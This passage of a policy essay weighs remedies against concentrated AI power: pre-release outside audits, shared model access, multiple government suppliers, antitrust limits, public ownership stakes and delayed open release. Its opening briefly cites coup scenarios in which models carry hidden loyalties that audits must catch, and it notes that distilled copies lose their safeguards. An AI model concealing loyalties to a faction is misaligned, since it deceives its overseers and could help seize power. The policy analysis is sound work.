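Outside audits are the best option because auditors can inspect a model without anyone else being able to use it. They address the hidden loyalties in Forethought's coup scenarios, provided that auditors examine models while they are still inside the company. Current checks mostly happen later, when a model is about to be released. Anthropic said the US government, AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch. The June executive order also concerns models that companies plan to release, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research would seem to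 fall outside it. An audit law would have to cover models according to their capability, whether or not they are for sale.

Unlike audits, sharing access to a model shortens a company's lead, but only if the other parties may use it for any purpose. Google, which competes with Anthropic, was a launch partner in Glasswing, but the partners had the model for defensive security work. Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally would go further. Each new customer gives criminals another possible way in, but the developer can close a stolen account as long as the model runs on computers that it or its cloud partners control. The developer can't cut off access to stolen weights this way. The larger problem is favouritism, since a company that chooses who gets protection first can reward its friends. A public body applying published criteria would be better placed to make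 that choice.

Having several suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one company. Officials also need a second supplier to be free to enforce their own rules, because enforcement can cut off their own agencies, as the June order did to the NSA. But having several suppliers means that several companies hold dangerous models, and any of them could be careless.

Antitrust law is slow, and splitting a leading company in two could create rivals with more reason to rush. The law is more useful for blocking mergers and exclusive deals, but it also has to allow some cooperation. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fake accounts to copy its models by "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about Chinese companies that were distilling their models.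 Copies made this way typically lose their safeguards, so preventing them hinders criminals, but it also protects the three companies from cheaper competition. Regulators could let them share evidence of theft while still forbidding agreements on prices or release dates.

Public ownership stakes do the least to reduce either danger. A small stake without votes changes little, and a large one moves power from the company to the government, which helps only if courts and legislatures can still restrain the government. In the narrow corridor framework, a large stake strengthens the state but not society.

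Delayed open release is the only remedy here that gives ordinary people a model no company or government can switch off, which helps protect them from both. The Centre for Future Generations describes two endings to the same scenario, and open models are common in both. In "Decentralised mayhem", a sudden improvement reaches criminals before most firms have prepared. In "A bright winter", progress slows, large firms and essential services adopt strong defences, and open models keep prices low. Cybercrime still rises, but society copes. Both endings are invented, but the contrast suggests that open release is safer once defenders have had time to prepare for what a model can do.
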